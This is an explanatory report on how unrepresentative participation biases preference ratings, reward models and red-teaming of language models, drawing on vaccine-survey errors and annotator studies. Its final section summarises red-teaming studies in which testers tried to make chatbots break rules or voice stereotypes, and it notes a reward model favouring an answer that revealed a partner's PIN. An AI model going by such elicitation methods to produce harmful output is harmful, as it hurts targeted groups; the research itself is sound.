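effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

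For the 8,800 raters, this is about 170. Meng estimates that in 2016, the correlation between planning to vote for Donald Trump and telling pollsters so was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) were about as informative as a random sample of 400.

The developer can't calculate ρ from the ratings, because everyone in the dataset took part. Finding it requires an outside measure of what the whole population thinks.

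### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

COVID-19 vaccination was a rare case with such a measure, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three surveys.

The largest survey, Delphi–Facebook, invited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. Harvard (2021) reported that by the end of May 2021, it put the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose at 70%, while the CDC's figure was 53%. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and the pollster Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per wave but was about 4 points off in mid-May. Its 95% confidence intervals included the CDC's figure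 in 10 of 11 waves.

According to Bradley and colleagues, the Delphi–Facebook survey in April was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Under Meng's formula, a correlation of about 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to produce a 17-point error in the estimated vaccination rate in a country with some 258 million adults.

Mistrust may have contributed to the surveys' errors. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, suggests that people opposed to vaccines avoided surveys about the pandemic, and that those suspicious of the government may have avoided the Census Bureau's in particular. Fewer than 8% of the households invited to the Bureau's survey responded. But suspicion of the government can't be the whole explanation, because the Facebook survey, which universities ran with the company, had the larger error. Bradley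 and colleagues suggest that party loyalty may also have contributed, but neither survey asked which party people supported.

Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, and 24 of those overestimated it. The Axios–Ipsos panel probably did well because Ipsos writes to a random sample of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to people who have neither. Someone like Ruth's neighbour, who owns only an old phone, could therefore take part.

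### From votes to rewards

A reward model learns from votes like those for X and Y. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference between the two answers' scores gives:

r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is the share of raters who choose X. If everyone voted, *p* would be 52% and the difference would be +0.080. With the actual raters, *p* is 48.2% and the difference is −0.073, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

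Further training can greatly magnify this error. A common method rewards the language model for high-scoring answers but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of writing X rather than Y by:

exp[(r(X) − r(Y)) / β]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out writing X and Y equally often, and β is 0.1. Training on everyone's preferences would make it choose X 69% of the time, but training on the raters' preferences would make it choose X only 33% of the time. An error of about 4 points in the votes becomes a 36-point difference in what users see. Real training is messier, because the reward model has to fit many pairs of answers at once.

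Some disagreements would remain even if everybody took part. If only 40% of group A preferred X, then 48% of all users would prefer it and X would lose, even though group B strongly prefers it. Recruiting more of group B could not fix this, because the cause would be the developer's choice to give each answer a single score.

### Weighting, and how it fails

If the developer knows that group B makes up 20% of users, it can weight each rater by their group's share of users divided by its share of raters. Group A is 80% of users and 90.9% of raters, so each member gets a weight of 0.88. Group B is 20% of users and 9.1% of raters, so each member gets a weight of 2.2. The weighted result is 52%, so X wins. Weighting adds a little random error, about as much as losing 13% of the raters would.

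The same weights can go into reward-model training, where each comparison counts in proportion to its weight:

maximise the sum of w × ln(probability the model gives to the rater's choice)

*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) applies this approach to data from an online wine shop, giving more weight to comparisons between wines that customers seldom encounter. The weights correct for which products people see rather than which people respond, but the mathematics is the same.

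Weighting by group works only if the raters in each group have the same preferences as the rest of the group. Suppose half of group B trusts the developer. Of the people in this half, 7% take part and 65% prefer X. The other half mistrusts the developer, perhaps because, like Ruth, they lost their benefits to a computer error. Of these people, 1% take part and 95% prefer X. Overall, 4% of group B still take part and 80% still prefer X. But 700 of the group's 800 raters trust the developer, so only 68.75% of its raters choose X.

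| Who counts | Share preferring X | Reward difference, r(X) − r(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 52.0% | +0.080 |
| Raters, if those in group B are typical of it | 48.2% | −0.073 |
| The same raters, weighted by group | 52.0% | +0.080 |
| Raters, if trust affects who takes part in group B | 47.2% | −0.114 |
| The same raters, weighted by group | 49.75% | −0.010 |

Weighting by group brings X closer to a majority, but the wrong option still wins. Recruiting by quota until group B supplied 20% of raters would give the same result, because the extra recruits would also be mostly trusting. The data are missing not at random because, within group B, 6.3% of people who prefer Y take part, compared with 3.4% of those who prefer X.

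The vaccine surveys show this happening in practice. Delphi–Facebook did not weight by education or race, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. But the Household Pulse survey weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points. How the researchers recruited people mattered more than how they weighted the responses. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos panel using only age and gender, the main traits Delphi–Facebook used, the panel's estimate became 1 point worse but was still only 2 points too high. Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high that month.

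### Selection models

Instead of assuming that raters resemble the rest of their group, a developer can try to estimate how they differ. The economist James Heckman's selection model uses two equations:

a person takes part if a + b × payment + u > 0

a person prefers X if c + e > 0

Here *u* stands for everything else that makes someone willing to take part, including trust, and *e* for everything else that makes them favour X. Weighting by group assumes that *u* and *e* are unrelated within each group. The selection model estimates the correlation between *u* and *e*, but it needs a variable that changes participation without changing anyone's preference, such as a randomly assigned payment.

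Suppose the developer offers extra money to randomly chosen members of group B, and this raises participation from 7% to 10% among the trusting half and from 1% to 4% among the mistrustful half. The share of the group's raters who choose X rises from 68.75% to 73.6%. Because the extra money was offered at random, this suggests that reluctant people like X more than those who participate readily, and that people who still don't participate may like it even more.

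Researchers have used this method in surveys. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) surveyed professors at 158 US institutions and randomly offered them a gift-card lottery, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, both, or neither. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), offering both incentives and sending two reminders raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%.

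That is a large relative increase, but over 95% of the professors still did not respond. Estimating what they would have said requires an assumption about how *u* and *e* are distributed, usually a bell curve, and data from those who did respond can't confirm that it holds for everyone else. People who would not respond for any payment never affect the estimate.

### Bounds

A more cautious approach is to calculate the full range of results compatible with the data. Without any assumptions, this range is too wide to be useful. In the split example, 4,150 of the 100,000 users chose X and 91,200 did not vote, so X's true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 95%.

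The developer can narrow the range by limiting how strongly preference affects participation. If people who prefer X are *k* times as likely to take part as people in the same group who prefer Y, then:

true odds of preferring X = odds among raters / k

Suppose the developer accepts group A's 45% but allows *k* in group B to range from 0.5 to 2. X's share of all users is then between 46.5% and 52.3%, so either answer could be winning. Allowing the same range of *k* for group A widens X's possible share to between 34% and 66%. The weighted result is also fragile, because X actually wins if people in group B who prefer Y are just 6% more likely to take part than those who prefer X.

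*Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (Guo, Kong and Liu, 2025) presents averages that limit the worst possible error, assuming each person's probability of leaving a rating is at least some known minimum. In its simplest example, half of raters would give a score of 1 and half a score of 2. Those who would give a 1 always respond, but those who would give a 2 respond only with probability *q*, so the observed average approaches (1 + 2q) / (1 + q). If *q* is 20%, this is 1.17 instead of the true average of 1.5. When participation may be as low as 1%, as in the mistrustful half of group B, very different populations could produce the same ratings, and no method of averaging can distinguish them.

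Andridge tested a related approach on the vaccine surveys. She predicted each respondent's vaccination status from traits such as age and education, and compared respondents' average prediction with the population's. She then varied an assumption about how much participation depended on vaccination itself, from not at all to entirely. The resulting ranges of estimates included the CDC's figure in every wave of both surveys, while the surveys' own confidence intervals included it only twice.

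These ranges were wide because age, education and the other traits predicted vaccination only moderately well. For vaccine hesitancy, which has no independent count, they were 30 to 40 points wide on average. The method also assumes that any hidden difference between respondents and others is in the same direction as the visible one. This was true of vaccination and would be true of group B, but the method would correct in the wrong direction for a mistrustful minority whose preferences were opposed to those of its demographic group.

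### Measuring trust directly

The developer could ask raters whether they trust it and weight their ratings by the answer. In the split example, each of the 100 mistrustful raters would represent 100 users, and each of the 700 trusting raters in group B would represent about 14. This restores the correct 52%, but the estimate has as much random error as one from about 5,100 equally weighted raters instead of 8,800.

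The developer would also need to know what share of group B is mistrustful. It can't learn this from its own raters, because only 12.5% of them are mistrustful, compared with half of the group. An outside survey might miss mistrustful people too, but X wins the weighted vote if the survey finds that more than a sixth of group B is mistrustful, so even a poor survey could identify the winner here.

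Mistrustful raters must also resemble the mistrustful people who refuse, and answer honestly. The simple form of Meng's formula assumes that recorded answers are accurate. If the 100 mistrustful raters hid their real preference, as Ruth did when she picked the answer she thought the company wanted, weighting each of them heavily would magnify the error.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Many chatbots let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and most users do neither. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality Estimation*, try to estimate the share of good answers from these ratings. This is difficult because dissatisfied users are usually more likely to respond.

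Suppose users have 1,000 conversations on one topic and leave 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Perhaps 40% of the answers were good, and 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users left a rating. Or perhaps 80% were good, and 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users left one. Both explanations fit the data. The developer has two counts but three unknowns: the share of good answers and the two response rates. Collecting more conversations therefore would not show which explanation is right.

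Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add assumptions about the response rates. Their best method assumes that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, while allowing both figures to vary by topic. They tested it on 10,232 model answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counting answers with a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good, and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true share of good answers, about 62%.

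| Dissatisfied users' maximum relative response rate | Plain average of ratings | Weighted by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as satisfied users | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 times as high | 18.0 points | 11.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 times as high | 36.3 points | 24.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 times as high | 43.0 points | 31.2 points | 12.9 points |

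The assumptions greatly improve the estimate when dissatisfied users do respond more, but otherwise the correction makes it worse than a plain average. The paper's abstract obscures this by giving the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points across the whole range, although the errors in the paper's results start at 2.5 points.

The test is also easier than real use would be, because the simulated satisfied users responded at rates averaging 7%, the figure at the centre of the method's assumption. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers can set the assumptions from their counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But converting these counts into response rates requires a guess about the share of good answers, which is what the method is meant to estimate. They argue that a rough guess is good enough. In 50 repeated simulations, the method's 95% interval always included the true value, but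 it was typically about 40 points wide.

For mistrustful users, the assumption might even be backwards. Raval's fraud study found fewer complaints per victim in heavily Black areas, so some groups may stay silent when a product fails them. Suppose the 1,000 conversations came from a community where dissatisfied users were only half as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The true share of good answers would then be 25%, but a developer who assumed dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to respond would estimate 62.5%, so the correction would hide the bad service.

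### When unequal participation does no harm

If taking part is unrelated to the answer, ρ is zero and so is the error, however unequal participation is. If 45% of both halves of group B preferred X, as in group A, X would get 45% whether 1% or 100% of the mistrustful half took part. How much annotators from different groups disagree has to be measured.

A low participation rate does not by itself bias the result. If 4% of people took part regardless of group or trust, X would get 52%, apart from random error. Recruiting more people from group A would make the result worse, even though it would raise the overall participation rate.

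Unequal participation can bias the average without changing which option wins. If 55% of group A preferred X, X would have 60% support among all users and 57.3% among the original raters, so it would win either way. The reward difference would shrink from 0.41 to 0.29, so training would still favour X over Y, but less strongly than it should.

A stable bias also matters less if the developer only wants to track changes. Reinhart and Tibshirani make this argument in *Big data, big problems* (2021) about the Delphi–Facebook survey, which they helped run. By early May 2021, its ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed well with the CDC's (rank correlation 0.8). A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did in late March. That is far more than the survey's effective size for estimating the national rate.

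This defends the rankings well, but the trends less well. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A developer could use biased ratings to check whether users liked an update, provided the same kinds of people kept responding. But if the update drove mistrustful users away, the average rating could rise because they had left.

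## Preference data: who gives ratings and how much it matters

In the hypothetical vote on stopped benefits, the wrong answer won because people who had claimed benefits both rarely voted and judged the answers differently from everyone else. Real rating data provide good evidence of how much people's judgments differ, but very little about who declined to give ratings.

### Who the annotators are

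Developers rarely describe their annotators. Anthropic's HH, a 2022 dataset of comparisons for training "helpful and harmless" assistants, is a partial exception. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that 115 people supplied HH's 169,352 comparisons, an average of about 1,470 each. At that rate, one person's habits shape almost 1% of the data. The published data don't link choices to annotators, so outsiders can't check whether some groups judged differently from others.

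Other datasets do link ratings to profiles. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between participants and 21 language models, along with the participants' scores for the answers. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings from two pools of people, who judged whether a chatbot's replies to provocative users were safe. Meta's Community Alignment, the multi-country dataset that excludes more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks, is the largest and most recent of the three.

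| Dataset | Annotators | Recruitment | Countries | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific | Born in 75 countries | All speak English; skews white, Western and educated |
| DICES-990 | 173 | Diverse pool | India (93) and US (80) | Roughly equal numbers of men and women |
| DICES-350 | 123 | Quotas by age and race | US | 30 white, 29 Black, 26 Asian, 22 Latino, 16 multiracial |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Data-labelling platform | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Includes 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |

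Paid online pools leave out anyone who won't or can't sign up, such as Ruth and her neighbour. Outside the US and UK, Prolific's members live mostly in Europe and North America, so for PRISM, Kirk and colleagues ran separate studies for 33 countries to spread recruitment more evenly. Their US and UK samples matched the census only on age, ethnicity and gender. In late 2023, about nine in ten PRISM participants were at least somewhat familiar with language models.

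Community Alignment has a broader reach, since two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. But its balanced group doesn't match the population's education levels, and balancing the participants doesn't reveal who refused to take part.

### Three pools, the same comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) tested whether an annotator's identity changes the rating by having three pools of Americans label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. The researchers chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people. Five people from each pool judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude enough to make someone leave the discussion, and whether it contained a threat, an insult, profanity or an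 attack on someone's identity.

The table shows each pool's odds of applying a label relative to the control pool's, calculated from the published odds ratios. A large gap means a pool's average rating of a comment differed from the control pool's by at least one point. Toxicity was rated on a four-point scale and the other labels on three-point scales.

| Label | African American pool: odds | African American pool: comments with a large gap | LGBTQ pool: odds | LGBTQ pool: comments with a large gap |
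|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 12.4% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 5.7% | 1.10 | 6.2% |
| Insult | 0.94 | 8.5% | 1.08 | 8.5% |
| Threat | 1.40 | 0.5% | 1.22 | 0.4% |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 0.8% | 1.04 | 0.8% |

Most of these differences are small. Even with the odds ratio of 1.40, the African American pool would mark only about 2.8% of comments as threats if the control pool marked 2%.

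The averages were close partly because the pools disagreed in both directions. One sarcastic comment predicted that people would call a white gunman mentally ill rather than a terrorist. All the control annotators found it toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. The opposite happened with a comment pointing out that a killer was black and his victims white. A model learns from individual comments, so disagreements that cancel out in the average can still affect it.

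Some of the large gaps must be due to chance, however, because each pool's average comes from only five ratings. If ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the averages of two groups of five ratings from the same pool would differ by a point or more about one time in ten. Goyal and colleagues point out that 71% of the comments with large gaps in toxicity ratings mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no gap. But they selected two-thirds of the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly more than expected.

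The recruitment may also have hidden real differences. The company that supplied the annotators accepted only people aged 18 to 35 and chose those who scored highest on a 50-question test of what counts as toxic. People who disagreed with the researchers' definition of toxicity were therefore less likely to be selected, although the test avoided ambiguous comments about the two groups.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a toxicity model on each pool's labels. They measured each model's accuracy as the probability that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a test of hate-speech detection, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did best (0.79), followed by the control model (0.75) and the African American pool's model (0.71). On a set of news comments, the order reversed, with the African American pool's model scoring 0.91, the control model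 0.90 and the LGBTQ pool's model 0.87.

Since the comments and the starting model were the same, the differences came from the labels or from randomness in training. The results don't show which pool's labels were better. Ordinary annotators had labelled the test comments, so a model that learned a minority's judgments well could score lower as a result.

### Differences within groups

A more recent study, *PluriHarms*, suggests that most disagreement is not between demographic groups. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Prolific members to rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The content of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Race and income did not predict ratings on their own, though with only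 100 annotators the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A trait that explains little of the variation can still bias an average if it strongly affects who takes part. Explaining 2.3% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. If participants differed from the population by one standard deviation on the mix of traits that best predicts ratings, the average rating would be off by about 0.15 standard deviations, or 4.5 points for ratings with a standard deviation of 30. That error could change the verdict on a borderline request but not on a clear one.

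Experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of a high harm rating, and no census quota covers it. If people who have suffered online abuse also mistrust technology companies and decline to rate, a pool of raters with the right mix of ages and races would still underestimate harm. Li and colleagues' data can't show whether this happens, because everyone in the dataset agreed to take part.

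Who takes part also affects which questions get asked. PRISM's participants chose their own topics. Older people talked more about travel and elections, while Black participants talked less about climate change than white participants did. If nobody like Ruth takes part, the dataset may contain no questions about stopped benefits.

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models by participants' preferences. One model fell seven places when they counted only people in Asia, and another rose seven when they counted only those in Africa. But the rankings also varied widely between random samples of 100 people, so part of these changes is probably noise. The models date from 2023, so the rankings are of little use for judging current ones.

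A simulation with the same data is more informative about who loses from unequal participation. Kirk and colleagues had small simulated panels each pick one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose better than mixed panels for the US sample as a whole but worse for its non-white members, a loss that a developer would miss by checking only average satisfaction.

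Full participation would not have satisfied everyone either. Even the most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models shown.

Developers can also change the labels by using specialists instead of the public. In DICES-350, Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of conversations. In most of these cases the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied the company's policy while the public relied on personal judgment.

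### What reaches the trained model

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how reward models treat a minority dialect. It examined 17 publicly available reward models using African American Language, also called African American Vernacular English. The team started with 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software to rewrite them with the dialect's grammar and pronunciation.

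The reward models were less accurate at identifying the preferred answer in the rewritten versions, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly scored the refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English, but scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher when the question left out the word "is".

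All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream versions of the same text. On text that people had written, however, nine models favoured African American Language, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no clear preference. Dialect speakers had rated similar software-generated text as only moderately natural (3 out of 5). The lower scores may therefore reflect awkward writing rather than the dialect itself.

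Mire and colleagues did not vary who rated the answers, so their study can't show that an unrepresentative pool of annotators caused the fall in accuracy. They found little African American Language in the preference datasets, which they suggest partly explains the drop. But a reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a large body of text, and may inherit bias from it. Developers also filter this text, and in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), a dataset builder describes quality filters that removed African American and Hispanic American vernacular.

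A researcher could separate these causes by training each of several base models on labels from different pools of annotators. If the accuracy gap changed with the labels, the annotators would be at least partly responsible. If it changed only with the base model, the model's earlier training would be a more likely cause. Goyal and colleagues varied only the annotators in their work on toxicity, keeping the base model fixed.

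The answers annotators choose from also limit what they can express. Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Meta's researchers had the pollster YouGov survey 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose among answers that reflected different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

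Developers usually collect comparisons by having a model write several answers to the same prompt. When models wrote four answers each, an average of only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Better recruitment alone can't fix a lack of variety among the answers. If every answer told Ruth to phone the benefits agency, her rating could not show that she wanted to hear about legal aid.

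### Candour and quality filters

People who take part may still not reveal what they think, or may have no settled opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for both problems before deciding how to combine ratings. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

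To measure inconsistency across PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated this ratio for each annotator:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in a random set of that annotator's ratings

The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

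The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per request and counted a request as harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Removing the inconsistent half of the annotators changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%), and removing the consistent half instead changed it for 11. The 18.6% figure seems to combine the two counts. PluriHarms also contains an unusually large share of borderline requests, whose verdicts change easily.

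More seriously, the ratio may not measure unreliability. Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give very different ratings within a theme. An annotator who rates a worried parent's question about self-harm differently from a request for methods will look less consistent than one who gives 80 to every request on the subject. The filter might therefore remove some of the most careful annotators, which could also explain why those who remain see more harm.

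Such filters might also remove people who mistrust the developer, though this is only a hypothesis. An annotator who answers freely about recipes but guardedly about the police might look erratic, and one who gives everything the same label to avoid revealing an opinion might look careless. But an annotator who always picked the answer she thought the company wanted would look reliable, so the filter would keep her ratings and remove those of a mistrustful person who was sometimes candid.

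The existing evidence is indirect. Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, age, income and other traits barely predicted inconsistency. This is some evidence that their filter would not mainly remove one demographic group, but they did not test trust as a predictor.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compared methods for removing spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. It found that some methods were much more likely than others to remove honest annotators who disagreed with the rest. On subjective questions, spammers often answered less randomly than honest annotators did. Under most methods, removing more annotators reduced the range of opinions without catching spammers more accurately.

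In DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Comparing the pool before and after shows who they were:

| Group | Before | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latino | 22 | 0 | 0% |
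| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |

The racial groups are too small to show a clear pattern. The gap between men and women is larger than chance would usually produce, but it may only mean that more men rushed.

A developer could test the hypothesis by asking annotators about trust before the task and comparing how many trusting and mistrustful people each filter removes. The developer should also repeat some items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, because different ratings of the same item are better evidence of unreliability than varied ratings within a theme. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost.

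### Pay and working conditions

How employers treat annotators could affect both the annotators' effort and their candour. An annotator whose pay depends on passing quality checks has a reason to guess what the checker wants.

Conditions vary widely between projects. PRISM paid £9 an hour, while Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 depending on country and education. Goyal and colleagues' supplier promised at least the minimum wage. Their annotators were also told that their identity determined their pool. The research team didn't receive annotators' personal details and limited how many comments were likely to be toxic. These protections might make a wary person more willing to answer honestly. But none of the three projects randomly assigned annotators to different conditions, so their data can't show whether better pay or more privacy improves ratings.

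*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, reports that companies often treat annotation as low-status work and that many AI teams resist diverse annotator pools because they see subjective judgments as a threat to reproducibility. For *Advancing Data Equity* (2025), Cunningham, Shao and colleagues surveyed 47 US practitioners who work on language data and found persistent tension between commercial goals and fairness. These accounts help explain why a company might not look for missing views, but they don't measure how working conditions affect the ratings.

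### What the profiles leave out

PRISM's profiles cover age, education, religion and familiarity with language models, among other traits. PluriHarms adds values, empathy and knowledge of AI. Neither lists trust in companies or government among its measured traits, and DICES-350 recorded only race, gender and age group. These datasets can show that a different mix of people would give different ratings, but not that mistrust determined who took part. Mistrust doesn't explain every absence, since PRISM's researchers recruited only English speakers.

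If researchers asked annotators a few questions about trust, they could compare the ratings of trusting and mistrustful annotators of the same age, race and education. The comparison would only cover people willing to join a rating platform.

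## Red-teaming: who tests models and what they find

When someone declines to red-team a model, the developer may miss a failure that nobody else would have found. In particular, a harm that only some people would recognise can stay hidden if none of them takes part. Rating chatbot answers is different because other people still rate the same answers when one person declines.

Suppose a chatbot tells people they can appeal against a benefits decision by phone, when the agency accepts only written appeals. Most testers would see a polite, plausible answer, but Ruth, who spent five months getting her benefits back, would notice the mistake and know that it could cost someone their income.

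Weighting can't fix this, because it can't reveal failures that nobody found. But while a small group can be outvoted in rating even if all its members take part, one red-team tester's report can be enough to get a failure fixed. A red team therefore needs a few people who know each kind of harm, but not necessarily in proportion to their share of the population.

### The chance of missing a small group

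Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the population, and its members are *r* times as likely to take part as everyone else. The group's share of willing testers, *s*, is:

s = r × p / (r × p + 1 − p)

If organisers draw *n* testers at random from the people who are willing, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is:

(1 − s)^n

The table gives this chance for a group that makes up 2% of the population.

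| Testers on the panel | Members as likely to take part as others | Members a quarter as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 60% |
| 457 | 0.01% | 10% |

Lower participation matters most for the middle-sized panel, which would probably include someone from the group at the higher participation rate but probably not at the lower one.

A group member who joins might test for something else. If each member has a one-in-four chance of testing for the harm, *s* in the second formula becomes *s*/4. With reduced participation, even the panel of 457 would miss the harm 56% of the time.

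Real panels may do worse, because organisers often recruit through one website or professional network, where some groups may be absent. But the calculation applies only to harms that outsiders would overlook, and nobody knows how common those are.

### Matching testers and raters to the targeted group

In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues examined whether it matters who tests a model and who judges the result. The paper's later version, also from 2024, covers 313 US residents, who earned at least a local living wage. Of these, 225 held 8,360 test conversations with a proprietary chatbot and 286 judged whether it had broken its rules, with many people doing both.

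Each tester was assigned a rule and tried to make the chatbot break it. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. The researchers planned for half of these testers to belong to the targeted group. Raters normally belonged to it, but the researchers also collected ratings from people who did not.

| Outcome | Members of the targeted group | Others | Statistically significant? |
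|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judged the hate-speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Raters judged the stereotypes rule broken | 44% | 41% | No |
| Testers succeeded, first measure | 41% | 35% | No |
| Testers succeeded, second measure | 26% | 29% | No |

Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other raters more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Only 17% of the conversations had both kinds of rater, so part of the gap may come from differences between the conversations.

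The paper's text gives a much wider gap for the two rules combined, 45% against 30%. This can't be right, because if outsiders judged each rule broken 41% of the time, their combined figure must also be 41%. The paper's table gives 39%, which is closer but still inconsistent with the separate figures.

The study suggests that outsiders can find failures about as well as insiders when they already know which group to target. It didn't test whether outsiders would think of the harm on their own, which is where the absence of insiders matters most.

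Matching also depends on people disclosing who they are. The project had no demographic information for 10.5% of participants, and another 5.4% preferred not to give their ethnicity. People who won't tell a technology company their race can't be matched to test or rate on behalf of their racial group. The researchers also recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than they wanted, and only about 4% of participants were known to be 55 or older.

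The researchers sorted conversations by topic from *STAR*, two earlier red-teaming projects and a set that ordinary users had flagged as undesirable. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but little more than 1% of those in any red-teaming project. Ruth's concern about benefits advice would fall under this neglected topic. The comparison is rough because the conversations involved different models and *STAR* steered its testers towards other subjects.

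The project gave testers rest breaks and let them opt out of tasks, but it did not report how the work affected them.

### When testers are the targets

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of red-teaming on testers. The team recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates many Koreans consider inferior. They advertised on two online platforms, one for professionals and one for students, and warned that the work could involve offensive content. They excluded seven of the 117 people who expressed interest because their questionnaire answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

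After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

Participants based their tests on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that local parents wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so the participant tested how a chatbot would portray such a parent. Several chatbot answers treated discrimination against graduates of less prestigious universities as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it. Participants consistently judged these answers harmful, though an outsider might mistake them for encouragement.

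Participants' distress rose sharply during the task (effect size 1.08, where 0.8 is conventionally large), as did their negative feelings (1.00). They also became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47). Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. One participant said that when the AI spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

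Yet most participants were willing to take part again, and 14 wanted more than 45 minutes. Many took pride in protecting others from biased AI. Kim and colleagues did not follow up with participants, so the study can't show whether the distress lasted.

The study also had no outsiders for comparison. Participants believed that people without their experience couldn't have asked such probing questions, but they were judging their own success. *STAR* found no clear advantage for insiders. The study also can't separate the pain of reading insults about one's own group from the unpleasantness of reading insults in general.

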